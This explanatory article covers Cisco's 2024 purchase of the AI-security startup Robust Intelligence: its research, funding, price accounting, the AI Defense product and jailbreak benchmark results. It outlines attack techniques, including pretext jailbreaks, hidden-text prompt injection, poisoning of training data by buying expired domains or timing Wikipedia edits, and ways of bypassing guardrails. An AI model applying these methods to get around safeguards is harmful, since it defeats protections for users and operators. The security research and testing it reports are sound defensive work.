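# Cisco's 2024 acquisition of Robust Intelligence

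## Robust Intelligence before the sale: founders, research and products, 2019 to mid-2024

Robust Intelligence was a San Francisco startup that tested AI models for weaknesses and filtered their inputs and outputs. In August 2024 Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, announced that it would buy the company. Warner gives the price as $400 million in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile published after the sale by Sequoia, a venture capital firm that was an early investor in the startup. Cisco calls the startup's work foundational to its AI Defense product and its Foundation AI research group.

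### Basic terms

The company worked first on predictive AI and later on generative AI. A predictive model outputs a score or a category, such as the risk that a card payment is fraudulent. A generative model produces text, images or code. Either kind can fail by accident or because someone deliberately makes it fail.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get a chatbot to write a phishing email by asking for it as part of a film script. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Invisible text on a web page might, for instance, tell an assistant to forward the reader's email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute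 of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term more broadly, for any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to an application's own prompt, and calls the hidden-text version "indirect". In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with the data used to train a model, for instance by adding junk mail marked as legitimate to a spam filter's training examples.

*AI model validation* means testing a model for errors, unsafe outputs and weaknesses before anyone uses it. A bank might give its loan model applications with missing or misspelt fields to see whether the decisions change. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it. For example, a tester might try to get the bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance. In "algorithmic" red-teaming, software generates the attempts and scores them. The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the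 share of attempts that get the forbidden result. This rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester chose and who judged the answers. A *guardrail*, or AI firewall, is a separate filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks any that break a policy, such as a reply that contains a credit card number.

### The founders and the problem they started from

Yaron Singer grew up in Tel Aviv, served as an officer in an Israeli special operations unit and went to the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007 for a doctorate on algorithms that work with limited information. He interrupted the doctorate to found a startup, Bidwave. Calcalist's *The man who’s restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, an interview from about January 2022 in an Israeli business newspaper, describes Bidwave as a tool for finding influential people on social media. Warner describes it as a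 system for working out what to pay social media users for posting advertisements. Singer did machine-learning research at Google for two years from 2011 and joined the Harvard faculty in 2013, where he won tenure early.

Kojin Oshiba grew up in Tokyo, apart from three years in Montreal, and studied computer science and statistics at Harvard. As an undergraduate he got special permission to take Singer's graduate seminar, and the two began writing papers together. According to Robust Intelligence's biographies of its founders, he also worked as a machine-learning engineer at QuantCo and helped found its Japanese branch.

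Warner traces the idea for the company to Bidwave, whose finished system kept giving Singer wrong answers. Shulman (2021), in *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global*, places the discovery at Google instead. Both accounts describe the same problem, which Singer explains with a route planner. A machine-learning model predicts the travel time for each stretch of road, and an ordinary algorithm then searches for the route with the lowest total predicted time. The algorithm treats the predictions as true, so it tends to pick streets whose times the model has underestimated, and a modest prediction error can produce a bad route.

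In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015), Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer proved a theorem about how bad this can get. In their setting, an unknown function assigns a value to every subset of *n* items. An algorithm receives examples, each made up of a subset drawn at random from some distribution and that subset's value. The number of examples may grow only polynomially with *n* (for example, as its square or cube). The algorithm must then choose at most *k* items whose combined value is as close as possible to the best available.

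The theorem concerns coverage functions. Each item covers part of a collection of weighted things, and a set of items is worth the total weight of everything it covers, with overlaps counted once. Choosing sites for billboards so as to reach the most people is a problem of this sort. Coverage functions look easy from two directions:

- They are learnable. From polynomially many examples one can build an approximation that is accurate, within any fixed margin, on nearly all sets drawn from the same distribution.
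- They are optimisable. Given the power to ask for the value of any set at all, an efficient algorithm finds one worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best.

Yet learning and then optimising does not work. Balkanski and colleagues proved that no algorithm restricted to polynomially many examples can guarantee more than a fraction 2^(−c√(log n)) of the best value, for some positive constant *c*. This fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The result holds for every distribution of examples, even with unlimited computing time. It also holds for coverage functions with only polynomially many things to cover, even when the algorithm is given which things each item covers but not their weights.

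The proof uses a case in which one good group of items is hidden among many bad groups of the same size, along with a stock of "masking" items. A small random sample contains only a few items from any one group, and the case is built so that a few items from the good group are worth the same as a few from a bad one. A large sample almost certainly contains enough masking items to cover everything by themselves. The samples therefore give almost no information about which group is the good one, which is what the optimiser has to find. Informally, a learned model's guarantee applies to sets that resemble its data, but an optimiser searches for an exceptional set that the data never contained.

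The theorem has a limited scope. The paper uses routing as an illustration but proves nothing about shortest routes. It also identifies classes of functions for which optimising from samples works. If the value of a set is the sum of its items' values, and each item enters the samples independently, an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best choice. The same is true for functions where a set is worth only as much as its best item, even though samples aren't enough to reconstruct those functions in full. The authors constructed the hard cases to be hard. Singer told Calcalist that his results nevertheless met a good deal of resistance from both industry and academics.

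### Attacks on loan models

The founders' joint work on attacks is much closer to a product than the theorem about billboards. By early 2019 Singer was studying how small changes to an input can flip a model's decision. Harvard Magazine's *AI and adversarial attacks* (2019) gave the example of a credit score that rises because an applicant's ratio of debt to total credit moves very slightly across a threshold. As one defence, he proposed keeping several classifiers in use so that an attacker cannot tell which of them is making the decision at a given moment.

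*Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, a 2018 workshop paper by Sarkar, Giebisch, Oshiba and Singer, tested this kind of attack on lending. It used 421,095 applications made in 2015 to LendingClub, an online lending platform that grades applicants from A, with interest of 5–8%, down to G, with 25–29%. Moving to the neighbouring grade changes the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points, so applicants have a reason to slightly misstate their answers. The researchers had no access to LendingClub's model, so they trained a neural network to imitate it. The network's grades matched LendingClub's for about 94% of applications.

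They then attacked the network. Most of their methods used its gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. An average change of 1.3% per feature made the network misclassify 95% of loan profiles. They also devised a cruder attack that changes one or two influential figures by a set percentage and doesn't require seeing inside the model. Changing only the ratio of loan to income worked quite well, and an applicant could do that by rounding either figure.

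To defend the network, the researchers trained it on all the attack types together, giving more weight in each round to whichever type was doing the most damage. The share of profiles it graded correctly under the worst attack rose from 50% to 70%.

The experiment's weak point is realism. The 44 features open to change included the applicant's FICO score, a credit rating that applicants do not report themselves, and the paper called for more work on which changes are feasible. Later research suggests that feasibility limits greatly affect the results, but not always in the same direction. *FraudBench* (2026) compared ways of testing financial-risk models. On the LCLD dataset, the number of successful, feasible attacks was 3.7 when testers filtered out impossible cases afterwards and 2,832.3 when they built the limits into the attack from the start. On another dataset, restricting attackers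 to features they could plausibly change suppressed the attacks. The basic finding of 2018 has held up, however. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) cites several recent studies in which financial models proved vulnerable to small, constrained changes.

### The company, 2019 to 2022

Most of the public detail on the company's first years comes from Warner's profile. Sequoia had invested in the company and had a reason to present it favorably, and the profile relies on the founders' memories, so its account of the turning points warrants some caution.

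By that account, Singer called Oshiba into his office at the end of a semester and proposed a startup, and Oshiba agreed before asking what it would do. They founded Robust Intelligence in the summer of 2019. (Calcalist's *Cisco to acquire Yaron Singer’s Robust Intelligence to enhance AI security*, from August 2024, gives 2021, but that cannot be right because the company closed its second funding round in March 2020.) Towards the end of 2019, Singer prepared a pilot for JPMorgan Chase that exposed weaknesses in the bank's predictive models. The bank turned him down after one of its engineers concluded that it didn't need such a product. Bill Coughran, a Sequoia partner and former Google engineering executive who became the company's first investor, then introduced Singer to the bank's head of AI and quantum security. In February 2020, a month before the pandemic arrived, the security head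 promised Singer a budget within six months.

Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, after a cold message on LinkedIn. Expedia's vice-president of data science wanted quality assurance at least as much as security. He employed many researchers with doctorates but little coding experience, and he hoped the software would catch faults in their models. The founders had shown him only a mock-up made in Figma, a design program, and they hoped contract negotiations would go slowly enough for their engineers to build the software. Three months before the delivery date, seven of the twelve employees left. Warner writes that they were discouraged at having won only one customer in a year and a half. Singer and Oshiba considered returning the investors' money but decided against it, and they delivered on time with a staff of five. JPMorgan Chase came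 back, and Deloitte, Intuit and the US government followed.

When the company first announced its funding, Global Venturing reported that it had 15 employees and 10 clients. That is hard to reconcile with the single customer in Warner's account, unless the ten included firms that were only trying the software. The company then grew quickly. In December 2021 Shulman counted about 50 developers and dozens of clients, including PayPal and the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine. The Calcalist interview a month later mentions sales of tens of millions of dollars, a surprisingly large sum for a company that had recently been down to five people, but gives no breakdown.

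These customers bought software for predictive models. SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) reported that the flagship product was the Robust Intelligence Model Engine, a platform for finding and fixing faults in models, which clients could run in the cloud or on their own machines. It grew out of stress-testing, in which a model is fed awkward inputs to see where it fails. The company most heavily publicized its AI Firewall, which inspected each piece of data before a model in use received it and immediately raised an alert or corrected the data.

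Most of the examples the company chose involve accidents. In one, an insurer's form supplies a year of birth instead of an age, and the model prices a policy for someone 1,985 years old. In another, airfares arrive in yen instead of dollars. In its funding announcement, Robust Intelligence described fraud-detection models that gave entirely different results depending on whether one text field had a capital letter. It attributed this to slight differences in format between data sources rather than tampering. Singer also told Calcalist that the firewall could have warned Zillow, the property company that shut its home-buying arm in late 2021 after its pricing model went badly wrong. He blamed the model's training on data from before the pandemic, when houses sold faster, which is a plausible but untested explanation.

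Checking that data looks normal protects less well against a deliberate attacker. *FraudBench* found that simple input validation, which flags values far from the average, is not a reliable defence for financial models. The strongest defence it evaluated was training on attacks, which is roughly the approach of the founders' 2018 paper. Robust Intelligence described a firewall that learned from the weaknesses of the particular model it protected, which is more ambitious than an outlier check. The company's announcement gave no detection rates, so there is little evidence of how closely the early product matched that description.

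### Funding

The company raised $3 million in a seed round before the pandemic and $11 million in March 2020, both led by Sequoia, and announced the combined $14 million when it came out of stealth. Tiger Global led a further $30 million round in December 2021. These rounds add up to $44 million, the total that SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence* gives for rounds announced between 2019 and 2021 (Globes' *Robust Intelligence to expand Israel activities after raising $30m* gives $45 million). Oshiba's biography in Gold House's *Kojin Oshiba* gives $60 million. Cisco invested an undisclosed amount in the startup before buying it, which could account for part of the $16 million difference. Calcalist estimated the company's value at its last round at more than $200 million.

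### The switch to generative AI

In January 2023, during a company retreat in Las Vegas, Singer was expecting to close a multi-year contract worth at least a million dollars with a large consulting firm. The firm's head of AI called to say that its chief executive had just returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where everyone was talking about large language models, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, and doubted that a product for predictive models was still relevant. Other customers put their plans on hold too.

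Singer set up a team of two engineers under Oshiba and gave them six weeks to build a working firewall for generative AI. The company then released a new version every six weeks, each with more test cases and protections, and within six months everyone in the company was working on it. The firewall's first paying customer was a Fortune 100 company that Singer met at a Cisco conference. The pilot revealed serious vulnerabilities in the customer's system. The startup also learned from it that companies were fine-tuning existing models, or training them further on their own data, to make them cheaper and more accurate, which created new security risks.

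Generative AI changed the company's purpose. Its tool, which Expedia had bought largely for quality assurance, now had to deal with people trying to make models misbehave, and this brought the founders back towards their academic subject. During 2023 the company's researchers got around the guardrails that the chipmaker Nvidia offered for language models and extracted personal information from a database that was supposed to be secure. They also found jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-4, one of which produced phishing messages, though many of their other attempts failed and the successful ones no longer work. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* reports both findings, and its author discloses that she worked at Robust Intelligence in 2021 and 2022. In 2024, according to Warner, the company also advised on the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and helped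 show that users could extract complete articles from models like ChatGPT.

### Published research, 2023 and 2024

The research with the clearest practical effect was about data poisoning. Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence co-wrote *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) with eight others, most of them at Google or ETH Zurich. Earlier work had mostly assumed that an attacker could get bad data into a training set. The paper examined how an attacker would do this and showed that it was cheap.

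Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later. By then some of the domains have expired, and an attacker can buy them and serve different pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. Previous attacks had needed to poison only about 0.01% of the data, but they also changed the captions, which a domain owner cannot do, so the comparison somewhat overstates the new method's strength. Another attack uses the snapshots that Wikipedia periodically publishes of its whole text. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just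 before it is copied and the edit will remain in the training data.

Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting against expired domains by including a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for every file in a dataset. A changed image would no longer match its hash, but harmless changes such as resizing would also break the match. They proposed that snapshots use a random order, or a delay long enough for moderators to undo bad edits. They notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the integrity checks. They knew of no real case of poisoning in a dataset of this size.

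*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Robust Intelligence staff and Yale researchers, presented an automated method for finding jailbreaks. The algorithmic red-teaming that Cisco later sold originated in that paper.

Anderson and a colleague, Alie Fordyce, also co-wrote the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy, with one co-author from NIST and one from Northeastern University. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It gave the field a shared vocabulary, though its guidance is voluntary and NIST endorses no company's product in it. The March 2025 edition lists Fordyce and Anderson under a new employer, Cisco.

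## The deal: announcement, price and what Cisco's accounts show, August to November 2024

Fordyce and Anderson became Cisco employees through a purchase that took about a month from announcement to completion. On 26 August 2024, Cisco (2024) announced in a blog post that it intended to buy Robust Intelligence. Tom Gillis, the head of Cisco's security business, wrote the post and gave no price or other terms. Cisco later added a notice at the top, dated 24 September, that the purchase was complete.

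On a later product page, Cisco dates the acquisition to October 2024. The September notice is better evidence, since Cisco wrote it as the deal closed. The company's financial reports don't settle the date. In its earnings release of 13 November, Cisco (2024) lists two acquisitions closed in the quarter ended 26 October: Robust Intelligence and DeepFactor, a startup that sold security for cloud software. The release doesn't give the day or price of either.

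The deal was small, in a busy market. SecurityWeek counted 178 cybersecurity mergers and acquisitions announced in the first half of 2024. Robust Intelligence had 79 employees at the time of the deal, according to Tribune Online, a Nigerian news site.

### Why Cisco wanted the company

Gillis's main argument was that Cisco could insert Robust Intelligence's checks into "existing data flows", since a large company's traffic already passes through Cisco's switches, routers and security products. He promised "unparalleled visibility into all of a customer's AI traffic".

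This would matter most for guardrails. A guardrail can check only the prompts and answers that reach it, so a startup selling one has to get each customer to connect its AI applications, often one at a time. A supplier that already handles the customer's traffic could in principle check many applications at once, including some the customer's security staff do not know about. But much of this traffic is encrypted, and Gillis did not explain how Cisco's products would read it.

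The argument is weaker for model validation, the other half of what Cisco was buying. Robust Intelligence's customers could use validation and runtime protection together or separately. Gillis listed data poisoning, prompt injection and jailbreaks among the threats the technology would address. But a filter on a finished model's traffic comes too late to prevent poisoning. Catching it requires checking the training data or testing the model, and owning the network gives Cisco no obvious advantage in doing either.

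As evidence of demand, Gillis cited Cisco's own AI Readiness Index, in which 95% of respondents expected AI to have a significant effect on IT infrastructure and security. The question was vague and Cisco had a commercial interest in the answers, which give little indication of how many businesses would pay for this kind of product.

Cisco's finances suggest a more pressing motive. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) explained that Cisco's customers were moving work to the public cloud and buying less networking hardware. In the quarter when the deal closed, Cisco's networking revenue was $6.8 billion, 23% lower than a year earlier. Its security revenue doubled to $2.0 billion, but grew by only 2% without Splunk, a security and monitoring software company. *Cisco Bolsters AI Security with Planned Acquisition of Robust Intelligence*,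 a note from the technology analyst firm The Futurum Group, describes Cisco's aim as protecting its lead in networking while winning share in neighbouring markets.

Cisco bought Splunk for $28 billion in March 2024. Robust Intelligence, even at $400 million, would have cost about 1.4% as much. In June, Cisco also announced a $1 billion fund to invest in AI companies. SiliconANGLE lists the model makers Cohere and Mistral and the data company Scale AI among the fund's investments.

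During the quarter Cisco also announced a restructuring, including job cuts, that would affect about 7% of its global workforce and cost up to $1 billion before tax. It recorded $665 million of that cost immediately, nearly all for severance. That charge was considerably more than the reported price of Robust Intelligence. Cisco said it wanted to become more efficient and invest in "key growth opportunities".

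### Why Singer sold

Singer told Warner that large language models were scaling faster than his company could. He concluded that he needed a larger partner to have the influence he wanted, and in the summer of 2024 he accepted Cisco's bid after receiving three other offers. Warner doesn't name the other bidders or say how much they offered. Cisco appealed to Singer because of its reach. "Cisco runs the internet," he told her, and he hoped to put his firewall in front of every AI application that used it.

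This account is plausible for a company of 79 people whose customers included some of the largest businesses in the United States, but it comes from a founder who had joined the buyer. Still, there are few signs that he sold because the company was struggling. Calcalist reported in August, without giving sales figures, that demand for the company's systems had surged over the previous two years and that the company had been planning a significant expansion of its small Israeli staff.

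### Cisco's earlier stake

Cisco had already invested in Robust Intelligence through its venture arm, Cisco Investments, and Gillis called the startup a valued member of the portfolio. An undated Cisco Investments portfolio entry, *Robust Intelligence*, also lists Cisco among the startup's customers, along with JPMorgan Chase, the payroll company ADP and the US Department of Defense.

Press accounts differ on how the investment led to the purchase. Calcalist wrote that the acquisition resulted from the activities of Cisco's $1 billion AI fund. SiliconANGLE wrote that Cisco had invested in the company "a couple of years ago" through Cisco Investments. Both could be true, because people working on the new fund could have recommended buying a company that Cisco already partly owned. But the fund was less than three months old when Cisco announced the deal, so it can't have been the source of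 an investment made in about 2022, and Gillis did not mention it in his announcement. SiliconANGLE's version therefore seems safer, although neither outlet gives its source.

### Where the $400 million figure comes from

In August, Calcalist, SecurityWeek and SiliconANGLE reported that the price was undisclosed. The figure of $400 million appeared about four weeks later. The index of stories about Robust Intelligence on CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, lists an article dated 22 September 2024 and headlined "Inside Yaron Singer's surprising $400M sale to Cisco". It is by Sophie Shulman, who had been writing about the company since 2021. The headline gives no source for the figure.

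The other main source is Warner's profile for Sequoia, in which she writes of a "$400M bid" and, elsewhere, of a company valued at almost half a billion dollars. Sequoia was a shareholder and would have known what it received, so the figure it published is fairly good evidence. But Sequoia also had a reason to prefer a large, round number, and Warner might have taken hers from the press, in which case the two sources are not independent. Cisco gave no figure in its announcement, its earnings release or its quarterly filing.

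Taken at face value, $400 million is about nine times the $44 million the startup had raised in announced rounds, up to twice its last reported valuation of more than $200 million, and roughly $5 million per employee. The comparison with the valuation holds only if the $400 million was the price of the company's shares, which Cisco's accounts leave in doubt.

### What Cisco's accounts show

When one company buys another, the buyer's accounts record the *purchase consideration*, what it paid for the business itself. Cisco's *Form 10-Q* (2024), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator, gives one combined figure for all the acquisitions it completed in the quarter. Cisco updated the total in its next quarterly report, which covers six months.

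| $ million | Quarter to 26 October 2024 | Six months to 25 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Intangible assets | 105 | 105 |
| Goodwill | 134 | 170 |
| Net liabilities | −14 | −16 |
| **Purchase consideration** | **225** | **259** |

The intangible assets in the first column consist of $93 million of technology and $12 million of customer relationships, which Cisco expected to last four years on average. It put no value on trade names. The customer figure is low given that Robust Intelligence's clients included JPMorgan Chase and Expedia, especially since it also covers DeepFactor's customers. The negative $14 million means that the two companies' liabilities exceeded their cash and other tangible assets. Goodwill is the part of the price that the buyer cannot assign to anything identifiable. Cisco attributes it mainly to "expected synergies", the extra value it hoped to get from combining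 the businesses with its own.

Robust Intelligence and DeepFactor together therefore account for $225 million of purchase consideration. If Cisco really agreed to pay $400 million for Robust Intelligence, more than $175 million of that (about 44%) is missing, because part of the $225 million was for DeepFactor. If DeepFactor cost $25 million, for example, the gap would be $200 million.

This is an inference from a press figure and a combined total. Cisco does not split the total by deal and says the acquisitions were not material to its financial results. However, its cash-flow statement supports the lower number. It shows that Cisco spent $217 million on acquisitions in the quarter, net of the cash the acquired companies held. That is close to the $225 million of consideration minus the roughly $13 million of cash that came with the two startups.

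### Where the other $175 million could be

The most likely explanation is pay that depends on staff staying. Suppose a founder's shares are worth $10 million at the agreed price. The buyer might pay $6 million when the deal closes and the remaining $4 million over three years if the founder still works there. A newspaper would reasonably report $10 million. But US accounting rules generally treat the $4 million as pay for future work, so the buyer leaves it out of the purchase consideration and records it as an expense over the three years.

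Cisco states in the filing that it agreed to pay certain employees of acquired companies additional amounts if they stayed. These payments cost it $297 million in the quarter, compared with $49 million a year earlier, and it estimated that up to $1.3 billion more in cash could follow. The figures cover all of Cisco's acquisitions, and most of the money probably relates to Splunk. They could easily include a further $175 million for Robust Intelligence, but they don't prove that they do. If retention pay did explain the whole gap, it would average at least $2.2 million for each of the startup's 79 employees, presumably with far more going to the founders and senior researchers.

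Share awards could explain some of the difference. Startup employees often hold options or shares that they will fully own only after working there longer. A buyer commonly replaces these with awards of its own shares. The part for past work counts towards the purchase consideration, and the part for future work becomes an expense. Cisco's total share-based pay expense rose from $661 million to $827 million over the year, again without a breakdown by acquisition.

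Cisco's existing stake is a less promising explanation for why the recorded total of $225 million is so far below $400 million. The stake could have reduced the cash payment. For example, an investor that already owned 5% of a company priced at $400 million would need to buy only the other 95%, saving $20 million. But US rules require the buyer to include the current value of its old stake when it calculates goodwill. Cisco's purchase consideration equals the assets plus goodwill, minus the liabilities, so the $225 million should already include the stake.

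The $400 million figure may also be wrong, or it may have been a maximum that included payments Cisco might never have to make.

Cisco described its first allocation of the price as preliminary and allowed itself up to a year to revise it. By January 2025, the purchase consideration for its acquisitions had grown by $34 million, while the value of the intangible assets had not changed. Cisco does not say whether the increase came from new deals or from revisions to the old ones. Even if the whole increase was for Robust Intelligence, and DeepFactor had cost nothing, $141 million of the gap would remain unexplained.

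Cisco spent $291 million on all its acquisitions in the year to July 2025, net of the cash it acquired, according to its annual report (Cisco, 2025). That total is more than $100 million below the reported price of Robust Intelligence alone.

How well the startup's investors did depends on what produced the gap. If the founders and staff agreed to make payment for some of their own shares conditional on staying, $400 million could be a true price for the whole company, and investors such as Sequoia and Tiger Global could have sold at up to twice the last reported valuation. If Cisco instead offered the staff retention pay on top of the price of the shares, the shares would have fetched no more than about $225 million, which is close to that valuation and could be below it. Cisco's published totals are consistent with both explanations.

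## From startup to Cisco AI Defense, 2025 to 2026

Cisco (2025) announced AI Defense on 15 January 2025, less than four months after it completed the purchase, and said the product would be available to customers in March. AI Defense protects the AI applications that a company builds for itself, and it controls which outside AI tools, such as ChatGPT, the company's employees use and what data they put into them. Robust Intelligence's technology matters mainly for protecting the company's own applications. Secure Access, a Cisco product that manages employees' connections to websites and applications, handles most of the control over outside tools.

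### How it works: one company's chatbot

*Cisco AI Defense* (Schwartz, 2025), a presentation by one of the product's directors, describes how the software would handle an application such as an airline chatbot that answers passengers' questions about their bookings.

1. AI Defense searches the airline's cloud accounts and lists the models, agents and connected data sources it finds there. The security team may not have known about the chatbot, since almost any department can now build one.
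2. Software then attacks the chatbot and scores its answers. The tests cover more than 200 subcategories, including at least 45 prompt-injection techniques and 30 kinds of private data. The software puts the same forbidden question in several ways. If a model refuses to explain how to hot-wire a car, for example, the software might ask again on behalf of someone writing a research paper. In Schwartz's sample report, a model passes 153 tests and raises alerts on 55, for a score of 74%.
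3. AI Defense recommends guardrails to match the failures. If the chatbot revealed other passengers' booking details, the airline's security team could turn on a rule that blocks personal data in replies.
4. Once the chatbot is in use, the filter checks each passenger's message before the model receives it and each reply before the passenger does. Cisco can run the filter in its own cloud, or the airline can keep the traffic in its own cloud or data centre.

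The airline should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, because further training can undo safe behaviour. Cisco estimates that testing one model by hand takes 7 to 15 weeks. Cisco sells automated testing, so its estimate is probably not conservative, but few companies could accept even a much shorter delay after every change.

### What came from Robust Intelligence

Jeetu Patel, Cisco's chief product officer, told CRN in *Cisco Amplifies AI Security With AI Defense* that Robust Intelligence had supplied the "core secret sauce" of AI Defense. Techzine's *Cisco AI Defense enables secure deployment of AI*, also based on an interview with Patel, describes AI Defense as a product that Cisco built "from the ground up" in about nine months, with Robust Intelligence integrated into it.

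Nine months before the launch was April 2024, and Cisco did not announce the purchase until four months later, so it may have started building its own product and then bought the parts it lacked. Cisco was already an investor in the startup and a customer, so it could also have planned around the startup's technology from the beginning.

| Part of AI Defense | Main origin |
|---|---|
| Automated attacks on models | Robust Intelligence |
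| Filter on inputs and outputs | Robust Intelligence's AI Firewall, with later work at Cisco |
| Control of employees' AI tools | Cisco Secure Access |
| Information on applications in public clouds | Cisco Multicloud Defense |
| Enforcement on network switches and servers | Cisco Hypershield |
| Data on new threats | Talos, Cisco's threat research group, and the startup's researchers |
| Alerts for security staff | Splunk |

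Patel explained in SiliconANGLE's *Unpacking Cisco AI Defense* (2025) how the Cisco parts fit together. For instance, Multicloud Defense detects which applications are running, and Hypershield can apply a rule on a switch in the data centre. The startup had nothing comparable. But these parts mostly determine where the checks happen, and Robust Intelligence was already selling the checks themselves. So "core secret sauce", though a sales phrase, seems more accurate than "from the ground up".

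### Why false alarms matter

Nearly all the requests a guardrail inspects are harmless, so even a low error rate can block many legitimate ones. For example, a filter might handle 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are hostile. If it catches 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it will block 950 hostile requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

- It stops 950 attacks and misses 50.
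- It also blocks 9,990 harmless requests, which is 1% of 999,000.

About 9% of the 10,940 requests it blocks are hostile. Catching every attack would barely raise that share, but cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

The assumed 1% is realistic for ordinary prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured false-alarm rates of 0.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter. Rates can be much higher for AI agents, which read the output of other software as well as people's messages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of harmless emails but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in a standard set of agent tasks. It would have stopped 69.1% of those tasks. Other detectors in the comparison flagged almost nothing, so a buyer would need to test a filter on the kind of traffic it will handle.

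Making a filter stricter can also increase false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on the attacks it had been missing. It then stopped all of them, but its false alarm rate on harmless pages rose from 1.1% to 38.9% with one type of agent and to 76.7% with another.

Cisco engineers Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* that attacks are rare in real traffic and that a deployed filter must have a very low false-alarm rate. They run each new version of the guardrails silently beside the old one, compare what the two would block, and then move customers over gradually. They give no false-alarm rate for their own product.

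### The DeepSeek test

Two weeks after the launch, the startup's researchers got far more attention for a test of R1, a model the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had just released, than Cisco had for the product. R1 came close to the best American models in reasoning and had reportedly cost much less to train. Singer and his colleagues, working with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, attacked it with an automated jailbreaking program.

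According to Cisco, the researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on topics such as cybercrime and misinformation. They set the model's temperature to 0, which makes its answers as predictable as possible. Software judged whether the model had refused, and people checked the jailbreaks. The attack success rate was 100%, and the test cost less than $50.

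R1's 100% attack success rate was less dramatic when compared with other models' results. SecurityWeek reported rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% for the rest. Futurism pointed out that the 96% was for Meta's Llama 3.1. On 50 prompts, that is two fewer successful attacks than R1. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of around 94%, so the test gives no good reason to rank R1 below Llama.

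Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test could not show this, because the researchers did not compare versions of R1 trained in different ways, and Llama 3.1 did almost as badly although it was not trained with DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek may have put little work into refusals, as one reader commented under Cisco's post. The researchers tested the model without any external filter and recommended that businesses buy one from a third party, two weeks after Cisco had announced its own.

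### How newer models do

Cisco's later tests were larger and more informative. In November 2025 it tested eight models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek v3.1. IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) reported that attacks spread over a conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) then tested 15 closed models from American companies. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also made a total of 6,986 attacks through conversations, where the attacker could rephrase a refused request or work towards it gradually.

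| Model | Attack success rate, single prompts | Attack success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Amazon's three Nova models didn't fit the pattern. They resisted conversations better than single prompts, and one had the lowest conversational rate of all, at 7.89%. The conversational rate of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on.

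These rates cannot show how much models have improved since R1, because the prompts and attacks were different. They also describe bare models, without the instructions and filters of a finished product, and the companies have since released newer models. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, offers a more direct comparison for DeepSeek. It found that the company's later V4-Pro model refused every plainly worded harmful request, but nearly all jailbreaks still worked.

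### Can a filter do better than the model?

Conley and Chang concluded from results like these that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). This argument for products like Cisco's assumes that an outside filter withstands persistent attack better than the model does. Independent research, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, has found that such filters can also fail against determined attackers.

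Swanda and colleagues at Cisco write that, to their knowledge, all current detection systems "can be bypassed under some conditions". They compare guardrails to antivirus software, which also misses new threats and relies on frequent updates. Every night their system collects research papers, security reports and other material on new attacks, and ranks it for human analysts. If an attack has a recognisable wording, an analyst writes a rule to catch it, and Cisco can release the rule quickly. The team also generates variations of the attack as training data for the machine-learning part of the filter. Releasing a retrained version takes several days to several weeks.

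This is a reasonable defence against methods that many attackers copy from one another. It offers much less protection against an attack written for one target, because Cisco may not hear about the attack until it has worked. Swanda and colleagues report that use by customers has confirmed the system's effectiveness, but they publish no detection rates. There also seems to be no public, independent test of AI Defense's filter. The evidence that the filter works is therefore about as thin as it was for the startup's first firewall in 2021.

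### AI agents and Claude Mythos

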